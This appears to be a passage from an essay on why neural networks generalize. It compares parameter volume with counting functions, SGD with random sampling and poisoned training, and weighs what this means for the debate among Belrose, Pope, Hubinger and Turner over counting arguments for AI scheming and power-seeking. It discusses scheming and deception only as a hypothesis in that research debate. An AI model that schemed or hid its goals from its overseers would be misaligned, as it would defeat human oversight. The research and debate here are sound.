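As with the 27-setting unit, the bias doesn't help with every target. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-bit network with a variant of SGD, it made more errors on complex targets. It did no better than guessing on truly random tables, and sometimes worse. It did somewhat better than guessing on tables that had the highest possible Lempel-Ziv scores but came from randomly set networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that networks pick up some regularities that Lempel-Ziv compression misses.

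### Weakening the bias

Good performance on simple targets could come from some property of the network other than the bias. Mingard and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that earlier researchers couldn't rule this out because they couldn't change the bias much. To vary it more, Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, which squeeze each sum into the range from −1 to 1. If the starting weights have a wide enough spread, a network of such units becomes "chaotic", meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They used ten layers of 40 units and varied the standard deviation of the starting weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8.

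At σ_w = 1 the distribution over functions was close to that of a ReLU network. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That is a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 1 in 89 for the ReLU network's most common function. With this probability, the formula for test errors gives a number above 1 until k reaches 45. Guessing produces only 32 errors on average, so the formula no longer gives a useful guarantee.

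The reason a factor of 10²⁵ isn't enough is that there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−αK, all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

2ᴷ × 2^−αK = 2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this at σ_w = 1. If α is 0.9, functions of complexity 120 together get about a thousand times as much probability as those of complexity 20, although each one is far less likely. At σ_w = 8, random settings nearly always produced complex functions. So the number of functions still matters on the measure reading, and a bias towards simplicity has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

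Training gave matching results. Mingard and colleagues trained each network from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs. The network with σ_w = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the one with σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one. The σ_w = 1 network, which is strongly biased toward simple functions, therefore had less of an advantage on more complex targets.

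In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a complexity limit and gradually raised the limit. The unbiased learner, which counts each function once, made steadily more errors as the limit rose. The error of the network with σ_w = 1 hardly changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, because the additional functions had so little weight. This is direct evidence against the old worry that a model must generalize badly if it can express too many functions.

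Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error rose as they increased the spread of the starting weights or added layers. They could not calculate the full distribution over functions for networks of this size, so the explanation relies partly on the resemblance to the seven-bit case.

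Chaotic networks can lose the preference for simplicity altogether. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues discussed Greg Yang and Hadi Salman's finding that, for some starting distributions, all functions seem to be equally likely. They traced it to settings deep in the chaotic regime, which tanh networks can reach but ReLU networks probably can't. For such a network, counting functions and measuring parameters would give the same forecast. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), researchers have also designed units that make a network favour complex functions. So whether measuring volume favours simplicity depends on the architecture and starting distribution. It does for the ones engineers normally use, which they chose partly because they work.

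### Transformers

The seven-bit network is much simpler than a transformer. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues looked for a similar bias in transformers in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). They drew parameters at random and measured the sensitivity of the resulting functions, the number of single-bit changes to an input that change the output. Random transformers mostly had very low sensitivity. They were less sensitive than random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, and both were less sensitive than functions drawn uniformly at random.

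*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for long inputs. Once inputs are long enough, a transformer of fixed size with random parameters has, with probability 1, at least one input for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. A function drawn uniformly at random has such an input only about 63% of the time, so the result doesn't merely reflect which functions are most numerous. It holds because a transformer combines information from all N positions of its input, so changing one bit usually changes the final sum by only about 1/N. Layer normalization can amplify such small differences, because it divides numbers by their spread, but it amplifies them strongly only in a small part of parameter space.

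Some very simple functions have no such inputs. PARITY outputs whether the number of 1s is even, so changing any bit reverses it. FIRST copies the first bit, so changing that bit always changes the output. Each can be described in one short sentence, but for long enough inputs, the parameter settings that compute them have zero total volume. The simplicity that transformers favour is therefore different from having a short program, and these two functions are extreme examples of simple functions that fall far below the ceiling.

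Zero volume in the limit doesn't determine what happens at practical input lengths. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of moderate length, the networks reliably learned FIRST but not PARITY. They also learned MAJORITY, which tests whether an input has more 1s than 0s and whose output rarely changes when one bit is flipped.

A strong simplicity bias can also hinder learning. *Sometimes less is more* describes a 2026 finding that the simplicity bias of transformers is so extreme that one can construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn the underlying function. Mingard and colleagues had warned in 2025 that if the preference for simplicity is too strong, complex functions become hard to find even when they are correct.

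## Image classifiers: whether training follows volume

The forecast for the seven-bit network assumed that training works like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. But SGD follows a path from its starting point, so it could miss large regions of parameter space and regularly end up in small ones. Researchers have tested the assumption mainly on image classifiers, because small classifiers take so little compute that they can be trained thousands of times.

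### Networks that fit their training set and fail

The question only arises if SGD could have found bad solutions. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorized random labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues report in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) that this took only moderately more computation than learning the real labels. But a network that has memorized random labels doesn't fit the real ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network can fit the real training set and still fail on new images.

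Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced networks that do exactly this by "poisoning" the training. They took a second set of examples from the same source and trained the network to get these wrong. The loss that they minimized was

L = (1 − β) × (average of −ln p over the training set) + β × (average of −ln(1 − p) over the poison set)

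where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and β is the share of poisoned examples in each batch. The first average is small when the network gets the training examples right, and the second is small when it gets the poison examples wrong. A network with enough parameters can bring both close to zero.

Huang and colleagues first tried this on the "swiss roll", a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% accuracy on new points. They then resumed training from various stages of SGD's path with the poisoned loss. Each time they found a nearby solution that fitted the training set almost perfectly but had a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. They repeated the comparison on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with ResNet-18. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 97.1% and poisoned training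 gave 28.2%. Both networks started from the same weights and fitted the training set perfectly.

So bad solutions exist, and SGD passes close to them. Huang and colleagues doubted that SGD itself is the reason training avoids them. They trained another image network on CIFAR-10 with 13 different methods, two of which didn't use gradients. With every method, the network generalized far better than a linear model with about 300,000 parameters, which fitted the training set perfectly but classified only 49% of the test images correctly. This suggests that the network's architecture matters more than the training method.

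### Estimating volumes

Huang and colleagues then estimated how much space surrounds the good and bad solutions. They defined a solution's basin as the nearby parameter settings with a loss below 0.1. Starting at the solution, they moved in a random direction u until the loss exceeded this limit, and recorded the distance r(u). If the network has n parameters, the volume of the basin is

V = ω_n × (average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions)

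where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With 3,000 random directions per solution, the good basins on SVHN came out at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones.

A small difference in radius can produce a volume ratio this large. The ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 269,722 parameters. In that many dimensions, a basin that extends 9% further in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

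The comparison is also between single basins, and there may be many more bad basins than good ones. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images with ten possible labels each, so there are 10^26,032 ways to label it, nearly all of them bad. A gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between one good basin and one bad one therefore doesn't prove that the good basins have more volume in total.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) calculate in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that an estimate from a few thousand random directions is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. (Belrose also co-wrote the overfitting parody.) Because the formula raises each distance to the power n, the longest distances dominate the average. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction in which the basin extends just 0.01% further counts for more than 10^147 times as much. A few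 thousand random directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones.

They made three changes. First, they sampled more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. They found these directions with little extra computation by using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already keeps. Second, they replaced ordinary volume with probability under the distribution of starting weights, because some parameters have no effect and make the ordinary volume infinite. Third, they counted a parameter setting as part of the region only if its predictions stayed within 0.01 nats of the original network's in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions.

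For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing such a setting at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 12 zeros for each parameter. The estimate covers only the region around one set of weights. It excludes copies elsewhere in parameter space that compute the same function with the hidden units rearranged. Scherlis and Belrose write that they still don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

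Scherlis and Belrose also poisoned a network with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. At the end of training it had a smaller volume than the normally trained network, as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. But for much of training its volume was larger, and the order changed only after about 30,000 steps, when its test performance also began to diverge strongly from the normal network's. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first just slowed the network's learning, and volume tends to shrink as a network learns. A large volume can therefore mean that a network generalizes well or that it hasn't learned much.

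In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) confirmed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that poisoned solutions typically have smaller basins, in most cases even when only 3% of the training examples were poisoned. They then added correctly labelled examples instead. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 600 of them. But when they measured basins by the loss on a small sample like this, the network trained on all the digits had a much smaller basin than one trained only on the sample, although it was far more accurate on new digits.

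This supports the idea that training follows volume, because SGD on the small sample never finds the excellent solution, which fits but occupies little volume. It also means that the solution with the largest volume may generalize badly. Pakman and colleagues similarly write that "generalizing well" isn't a property of the training set alone, since it depends on the new data. They consider the bias towards simple functions more basic, and the large volume of good solutions one of its consequences.

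Fan and colleagues also found exceptions. On the swiss roll and in modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), SGD found solutions with smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. They suggest that these tasks may have many such small basins, with a large total volume. If so, measuring single basins can't refute the claim that SGD follows volume. To test that claim, we need to compare how often SGD and random drawing each produce a given function.

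### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues made this comparison in their 2020 paper. Under random drawing, a function f that fits the training set S has the probability given earlier, which is its share of all the volume that fits:

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

The corresponding probability for training is

P_SGD(f | S) = ∫ P(SGD reaches f | θ₀, S) p₀(θ₀) dθ₀

where θ₀ is the starting point and p₀ is the distribution that supplies it. The measure reading forecasts training correctly if these two probabilities are roughly equal for the functions that matter.

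The main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, functions fit the training set. They trained the network a million times from random starting points, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each set of test labels occurred.

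Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used the fact that as layers become infinitely wide, a random network's outputs on any fixed set of images follow a joint bell curve. This is called a Gaussian process, and there are exact formulas for updating it on data. The team drew a million sets of test answers from the updated distribution.

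The average test error was 1.61% for random drawing and 1.88% for SGD. The two methods also agreed closely on individual functions. Both found the same 913 functions, which made up 99.96% of the probability under random drawing and 97.70% under SGD. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually differed by less than a factor of ten. For comparison, the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

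This is strong evidence against using the count as a forecast, though the agreement is less detailed than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole set of answers is roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. The agreement about 913 functions therefore mostly reflects agreement about which images are hard.

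The experiment also addresses the worry about large numbers of small basins. More than half of the possible sets of answers get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about 1 in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. For each number of errors, Mingard and colleagues estimated the typical probability of a function and multiplied it by the number of such functions. The accurate functions still had most of the total probability.

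Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other image networks, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. The details of training had smaller effects. With Adam, for example, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. They therefore distinguish the question of why networks generalize at all, which they answer with volume, from the question of how to make networks generalize slightly better.

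The agreement broke down when they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Random drawing then had a test error of 5.8%, compared with 13.4% for SGD. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random drawing but only 24.3% under SGD. Mingard and colleagues explain that noisy labels reduce the differences in volume between functions. When one function has far more volume than the others, SGD will probably reach it even if its path is somewhat biased. When the volumes are closer together, other features of the training process can determine which function SGD reaches.

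### Sixteen handwritten digits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled real networks instead of using the infinite-width approximation. They used the Guess and Check method, choosing every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The network was a version of LeNet, an early image classifier, with more than 10,000 parameters. It had to distinguish two kinds of image after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. Some choices of weights would fit these examples but get all 10,000 test images wrong. However, the random networks that fitted the examples had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions have more volume than bad ones, and called this the volume hypothesis.

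Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNet networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, and Guess and Check stayed about the same.

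Multiplying all the weights in one layer of this network by ten multiplies its outputs by ten but doesn't change which output is larger, so the scale of a randomly drawn network's weights doesn't affect its answers. But SGD minimizes the loss, which does depend on the scale. If the weights are large, the loss is close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly, so SGD practically stops. If the weights are small, SGD continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images.

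Chiang and colleagues had also compared only networks with similar training losses, after adjusting for the scale of the weights. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, their slides for a talk about the experiment, they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because Guess and Check mostly finds networks with higher losses. But the comparison should include SGD's ability to reach low losses that random drawing rarely reaches, because that is part of the effect in question. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training set, but nearly all of them did better on new images after the further training.

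| Training set | Random drawing, test accuracy | SGD, test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, correct labels | 98.4% | 98.1% | Mingard and colleagues |
| Digits with 20% random labels | 94.2% | 86.6% | Mingard and colleagues |
| 16 digits, large starting weights | 82.8% | 83.6% | Peleg and Hein |
| 16 digits, standard starting weights | about 83% | 96.3% | Peleg and Hein |

A function drawn uniformly at random would get 50% right on the 16-digit task. Volume accounts for the improvement from 50% to about 83%, and SGD for the other 13 points. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction here even without SGD, because random networks that fit the training set already do far better than chance. But volume doesn't fully predict what SGD finds, since SGD regularly finds solutions that Peleg and Hein conclude have only a small volume. With noisy labels, though, SGD did worse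 than volume alone would predict.

Several differences could explain why Mingard and colleagues found so much closer agreement. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues had already argued that it has proved accurate for finite ones, though they mention a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences when sampling finite networks more directly. Mingard and colleagues also required their random draws to produce outputs close to the targets of −1 and 1, whereas Guess and Check requires only that the correct class have the larger output. The stricter condition may favour networks that put more distance between the training images and the decision boundary, as SGD does. Finally, they used 10,000 training images instead of 16.

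Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. As they widened the layers, SGD generalized better, but Guess and Check hardly changed, and the share of random networks that fitted the training set didn't change. Wilson had suggested that wider networks generalize better because simple solutions take up a growing share of the volume. In these experiments, at least with up to 32 training images, the benefit seems to come from SGD instead. Adding layers made Guess and Check generalize worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

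### Larger training sets

In 2026, Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement. They cite a study by Yang and colleagues from the same year, which used much larger training sets and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. In many of its examples, most of the volume with low training loss consisted of networks that generalized at least as well as those trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

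Pakman and colleagues covered the range in between with 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Their three networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each of which could only be −1 or 1. Volume is then a count of networks, but there are far too many to check one by one, and a randomly drawn network almost never fits 600 images.

They therefore used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy level. It takes a random walk through the possible networks by changing a few weights at a time. It also keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. If a step would lead from a combination with estimate g to one with estimate g′, the algorithm accepts it with probability

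min(1, g/g′)

and then raises the estimate for wherever it is. The walk thus avoids combinations that it has already visited often. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates have the right proportions. Pakman and colleagues could then read off the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training set. The numbers fell so quickly on either side of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly land close to it.

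The advantage of gradient training over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew, across the three networks and both datasets. This fits both the large gap with 16 images and the close agreement with 10,000. Mingard and colleagues also found that the probabilities of individual functions agreed more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. But the networks engineers use don't have weights restricted to −1 and 1, and 600 images is still a small training set.

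A theorem in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) helps explain why random drawing would catch up. They draw the weights of a ReLU network with D layers of W units uniformly from a bounded range, keeping only settings that fit n training examples. They assume that a smaller network, with d layers of w units, could produce the right answers. The large network can then contain a copy of the small one. For the copy to work, the roughly wWD weights leading into its units must be close to particular values, but the rest can vary freely. If W is 1,000, D is 10 and w is 10, the copy constrains about 100,000 of the 10 million weights.

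Suppose each of these weights has a chance of about 1/q of being close enough. The settings that contain a working copy then have a volume of at least about q^(−wWD). A setting that gets more than a share ε of new examples wrong fits all n training examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). So among the settings that fit, the share with an error above ε is at most about

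e^(−εn) × q^(wWD)

This becomes tiny once n is well above wWD ln q / ε. The reasoning is the same as for the seven-bit network, where a large volume for the target guaranteed few test errors. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights and many layers, and find that the error of a random draw shrinks in proportion to wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed therefore grows with W, although the number of parameters grows with W².

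They also allow for wrong labels, but their limit on the error is then about Wε, where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. For a network with 1,000 units per layer and 20% wrong labels, this limit is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where Mingard and colleagues found that random drawing and SGD disagree.

With enough data, random drawing and SGD both generalize well, but this doesn't show that SGD chooses functions by volume. Two methods with different biases can both approach the right answers on new images if the training set rules out most alternatives. Networks with similar accuracy can also learn different functions. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the "neural tangent kernel", an approximation of training with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its test error was 1.69%, close to SGD's 1.88%, but the functions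 it found made up only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The results with few images or noisy labels, where SGD departed widely from volume, may be the better guide to behaviour that the training data don't determine.

Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't draw networks exactly in proportion to their volume, because SGD doesn't sample evenly within a single low-loss region. They find it more plausible that SGD chooses between whole regions in proportion to their volume. They also suspect that Adam and similar methods follow volume less closely than plain SGD, because these methods partly cancel out the unevenness in how parameters map to functions.

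### Starting from a trained network

In all of these comparisons, p₀ is a simple distribution of random weights. Current language models, however, are trained in several stages. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then train them further on examples of good answers or with rewards for successful behaviour. In the later stages, the starting point θ₀ is a network that already has extensive knowledge and abilities. The Pythia estimate gives an idea of how unusual such a network is among random ones.

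If training picked functions exactly in proportion to their volume, among those that fit all the data so far, the division into stages wouldn't matter. We could start with the volumes under random weights and remove every function that doesn't fit the pretraining text, then every one that doesn't fit the later examples. But later training starts from the pretrained weights and is usually short compared with pretraining. Suppose behaviours A and B both fit the later examples, and A has a million times the volume of B under random starting weights. If the pretrained network already tends towards B and would need large weight changes to produce A, SGD will probably produce B.

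The first volume we would need is therefore that of the starting points from which further training leads to A or B, weighted by how likely pretraining is to produce them. For randomly started networks, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the size of the region of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would correspond almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. For a pretrained model, p₀ would have to be the distribution of networks that pretraining produces, which has no simple formula. Drawing even one sample from it means pretraining another model.

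Training with rewards adds another difficulty, because the model's own actions affect which examples it learns from, so there is no fixed training set S to condition on. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour, but their experiments on language models so far only measure how the volume around Pythia 31M changes during pretraining and with the cutoff. Those experiments don't compare two behaviours that fit the same later training.

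## Points on a line: what went wrong in the count

No one in the dispute about scheming defends counting functions as a way to predict what training will produce. They disagree about why the count fails, which matters because the reason determines which other arguments fail too. If it is always a mistake to treat possibilities as equally likely, then every argument that infers what is likely from what is true of most possibilities needs other support, including the argument for scheming. If the mistake was only to count functions instead of parameter settings, counting parameter settings might repair the argument for scheming.

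Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, answered Belrose and Pope with an exercise in finding the flaw in an argument. In the exercise, the data are a few points on a straight line, and a learner picks a computer program that reproduces them.

1. There is only one way to learn the line.
2. A program that memorizes the points can do anything it likes elsewhere, so there are many ways to memorize.
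3. The many ways to memorize therefore have more total probability than the one way to learn the line.
4. So the learner will memorize the points.

Hubinger places the error in step 1. There is only one line, but a huge number of programs compute it. Some use different methods, and others are the shortest program with comments or other useless text added.

Suppose every program is 100 bits long and all 2¹⁰⁰ programs are equally likely. The shortest instructions for the line take 20 bits, and the computer ignores the other 80. A lookup table that stores the data points takes 70 bits. The remaining 30 can be useless text, or they can determine the outputs at new points.

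| | Line | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that must have particular values | 20 | 70 |
| Free bits | 80 | 30 |
| Programs | 2⁸⁰, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2³⁰, about 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| Different functions | 1 | up to 2³⁰ |

Counting functions favors memorizing by up to a billion to one, whereas counting programs favors the line by 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) to one. Each extra data point lengthens the table of memorized points but not the instructions for the line, so the line's advantage grows with the amount of data.

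Some programs fall between these extremes, such as "the line, except at one new point". Suppose the instruction to make an exception takes 10 bits, and the details (which point, and what to output there) take another 12. Each of the 2¹² such functions then has 2⁵⁸ programs, for a total of 2⁷⁰, about a thousandth as many as the line has. The 12 bits of detail don't affect this total, because each bit doubles the number of functions and halves the number of programs for each. Only the 10 bits that all the exceptions share reduce it.

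### Indifference and random chords

Belrose and Pope's published explanation is much broader than Hubinger's. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they blame the principle of indifference itself, which they consider invalid in general. It seems to work for coins and dice only because people make them to land evenly. Even for dice, the principle fails if we describe the outcomes in more detail. If all of a die's final orientations were equally likely, dice would regularly come to rest tilted on a corner. If we describe the outcomes in less detail, any event gets a probability of 50%, because it either happens or doesn't.

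Bertrand's chord paradox, from 1889, is the classic example of this problem. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we choose the chord. If we choose two random endpoints, we can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The chord is then longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is 1/3 of the circumference. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, the chord is long enough when the point is on the inner half of the radius, which gives 1/2. If we choose a random midpoint inside the circle, it must lie within a concentric circle of half the radius, which has 1/4 of the area.

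The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem does have a single answer. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so he thought the answer shouldn't depend on them. If someone throws straws at the circle from far away, only 1/2 meets this condition. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same condition gives 1/4 if the person throws darts to mark the midpoints, and 1/3 if they use a spinner to choose an endpoint and a direction. Symmetry alone therefore can't determine the answer.

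Belrose said in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that rejecting the principle of indifference is enough to defeat the counting argument for scheming. The essay's later discussion of whether AI systems really have goals is for readers who still accept some version of the principle, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer's, which applies only to the variables that explain the others.

But the overfitting example doesn't show that uniform distributions always mislead. In the Guess and Check experiments, a uniform distribution over weights predicted fairly good generalization, while a uniform distribution over functions predicted chance performance. Belrose and Pope could reply that the distribution over weights worked because of facts about neural networks that researchers had to discover. That is a good reason to check a uniform distribution against experiments before relying on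 it, but it isn't a reason to reject all uniform distributions.

Indifference can also serve, more modestly, as a guide to betting under ignorance. Someone who must bet on a loaded die without knowing which side it favours can reasonably give each side a chance of 1/6, even though the sides aren't equally likely. Carlsmith defends a "hefty" initial probability for overfitting in a similar way. However, counting addition tables gives SGD a chance of 1 in 10^185,000,000 of learning to add, and ignorance of how SGD arrives at a function can't justify such near-certainty that it will fail.

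*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the May 2026 post that uses Bertrand's paradox, takes a position between these. Its author thinks counting can provide some evidence, but compares counting to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the share of possible minds that are friendly to humans may likewise depend on how we describe the possibilities. One commenter replied that almost any description would give friendly minds a tiny share. The author answered that this was itself a counting argument about counting arguments and had the same weakness.

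The commenter then suggested a more definite set of possibilities, namely all the ways of setting the weights of an enormous transformer. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly. The author thought this was a more reasonable starting point, but replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. We don't know whether training favours friendliness as strongly as evolution favours legs, and we can't find out by counting the possible weights.

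The commenter made up some numbers to illustrate how much training could matter. A random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, one built from a pretrained model about 20%, and one with further training perhaps 50%. The commenter still thinks the original count is informative, but agrees that almost all the work is finding out what training does. With numbers like these, ignoring the original count would barely change the forecast.

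### Functions instead of parameter settings

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, thinks the mistake was narrower. In the draft, Belrose and Pope explained that the overfitting and scheming arguments both go wrong by counting functions instead of the parameter settings that produce them. Turner considers the published version weaker because it leaves readers to work out that the problem is indifference over functions. Belrose replied that applying indifference to functions is no worse than applying it to anything else.

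Belrose's and Turner's positions are closer than this suggests. Belrose says that an early draft used measure theory, and that saying there are "lots of ways" for a network to do something means that such networks have a high measure. Someone then has to choose a measure, defend it and show that these networks have a high measure under it, which Belrose regards as an empirical matter. Turner similarly wants to know how much of parameter space leads to scheming.

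The image experiments support Turner's explanation of the overfitting case, and he cites evidence of this kind as a reason to prefer counting parameter settings. But SGD's results departed from what parameter volume predicts when the labels were noisy or the images very few, so counting parameter settings instead of functions corrects most, but not all, of the error in those experiments.

Turner adds that anyone who measures parameter space must allow for the network's internal symmetries. In the seven-bit network, we can rearrange the 40 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing the function. There are 40! ways to do this, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷, and two such layers give about 7 × 10⁹⁵ arrangements. This multiplies the volume of nearly every function by the same factor, so it doesn't explain why one function is more common than another. The explanation has to come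 from how freely the parameters can vary within each arrangement. Similarly, in the line exercise, we can add comments to any program, but the short program leaves more room for them.

Hubinger said he would be much happier with the draft's explanation. He agrees that counting functions is never sound, and says his own arguments for deceptive systems have always concerned parameter settings. Turner finds this hard to believe, partly because Hubinger once presented the argument by counting broad types of model. But both agree that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the corrected count for scheming.

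Belrose pointed out that researchers already have a good approximation to the distribution over functions, the Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used for random sampling. Hubinger replied that this is exactly the kind of counting argument he likes, but that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose answered that Hubinger should then produce such an argument, because no published argument for scheming uses the Gaussian process. This seems fair. The Gaussian process gives probabilities for the labels of particular images, and no one has specified which patterns of outputs would count as scheming.

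Turner therefore considers the argument for scheming unfinished. Showing whether schemers occupy most of the relevant volume would provide real evidence either way. For now, he thinks the count provides almost no evidence, which lowers his estimate of the risk because he thinks much of the concern rested on it.

Turner applies the same standard to his own work. He had proved theorems showing that most goals make it worthwhile to gain power, and he now describes these papers as irrelevant counting arguments. The theorems are still true, but "most" in them refers to a set of possible goals, and they don't address which goals SGD tends to produce. Another participant asked Hubinger whether the general idea of instrumental convergence (that very different goals make it useful to acquire power and resources) fails for the same reason. Hubinger thinks it is still evidence of danger, as long as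 one counts algorithms and not functions.

Belrose objects that there may be no fact about which algorithm a network is running. The parameters are definite, and so is the function they compute, but an algorithm is a description at some level in between, and different descriptions may fit equally well. If so, a count of algorithms depends on which descriptions we use, just as the answer to Bertrand's chord problem depends on how the chords are chosen. Counting parameter settings avoids this problem, but we can't learn much about goals or deception from it until someone explains how to recognize them in the parameters.

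### Guided search

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges objects to treating training as a random draw. Gyges points out that creationists have long calculated that a working protein is too improbable to exist, with odds such as 1 in 10⁷⁷ or 1 in 10¹⁵⁰. But evolution builds proteins by accumulating small changes that work, rather than assembling them in one go, and working proteins often resemble each other. The proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% similar, so it is much easier to get one from the other than to make either from nothing.

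The size of a search space is a poor guide to how hard the search is. Suppose exactly one string of 100 bits is correct. A random guess has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 1 in 10³⁰. But if we can flip one bit at a time and learn after each flip whether the string has improved, we need to test at most 100 flips.

Gyges finds the same error in a 2024 argument by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They illustrate it with the roughly 10²⁷⁰ situations that can arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges replies that autocorrect also has far too many possible outputs to check one by one, yet it works better than chance. The no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent this, because the problems people want to solve have much in common.

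This explains how SGD can find a function that fits the training data among so many that don't, but not why the network does well on new data. If we get feedback on only the first 60 bits of the string, we can correct all of those, but the other 40 stay as they were at the start. If they started at random, the chance that all 40 are correct is still 1 in 2⁴⁰. Feedback on one part helps with the rest only if the two are connected. In a neural network they are, because each weight affects the outputs for many inputs, so fitting the training examples also changes the answers to new ones. Gyges's point about structure is therefore more useful here than the point about search.

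The experiments also show that networks can generalize without guided search. In Guess and Check, the random networks that fitted the training examples did much better than chance on new digits, although Gyges writes that an untrained network outputs either nothing or white noise. Guidance matters, but it can't be the only reason counting functions failed.

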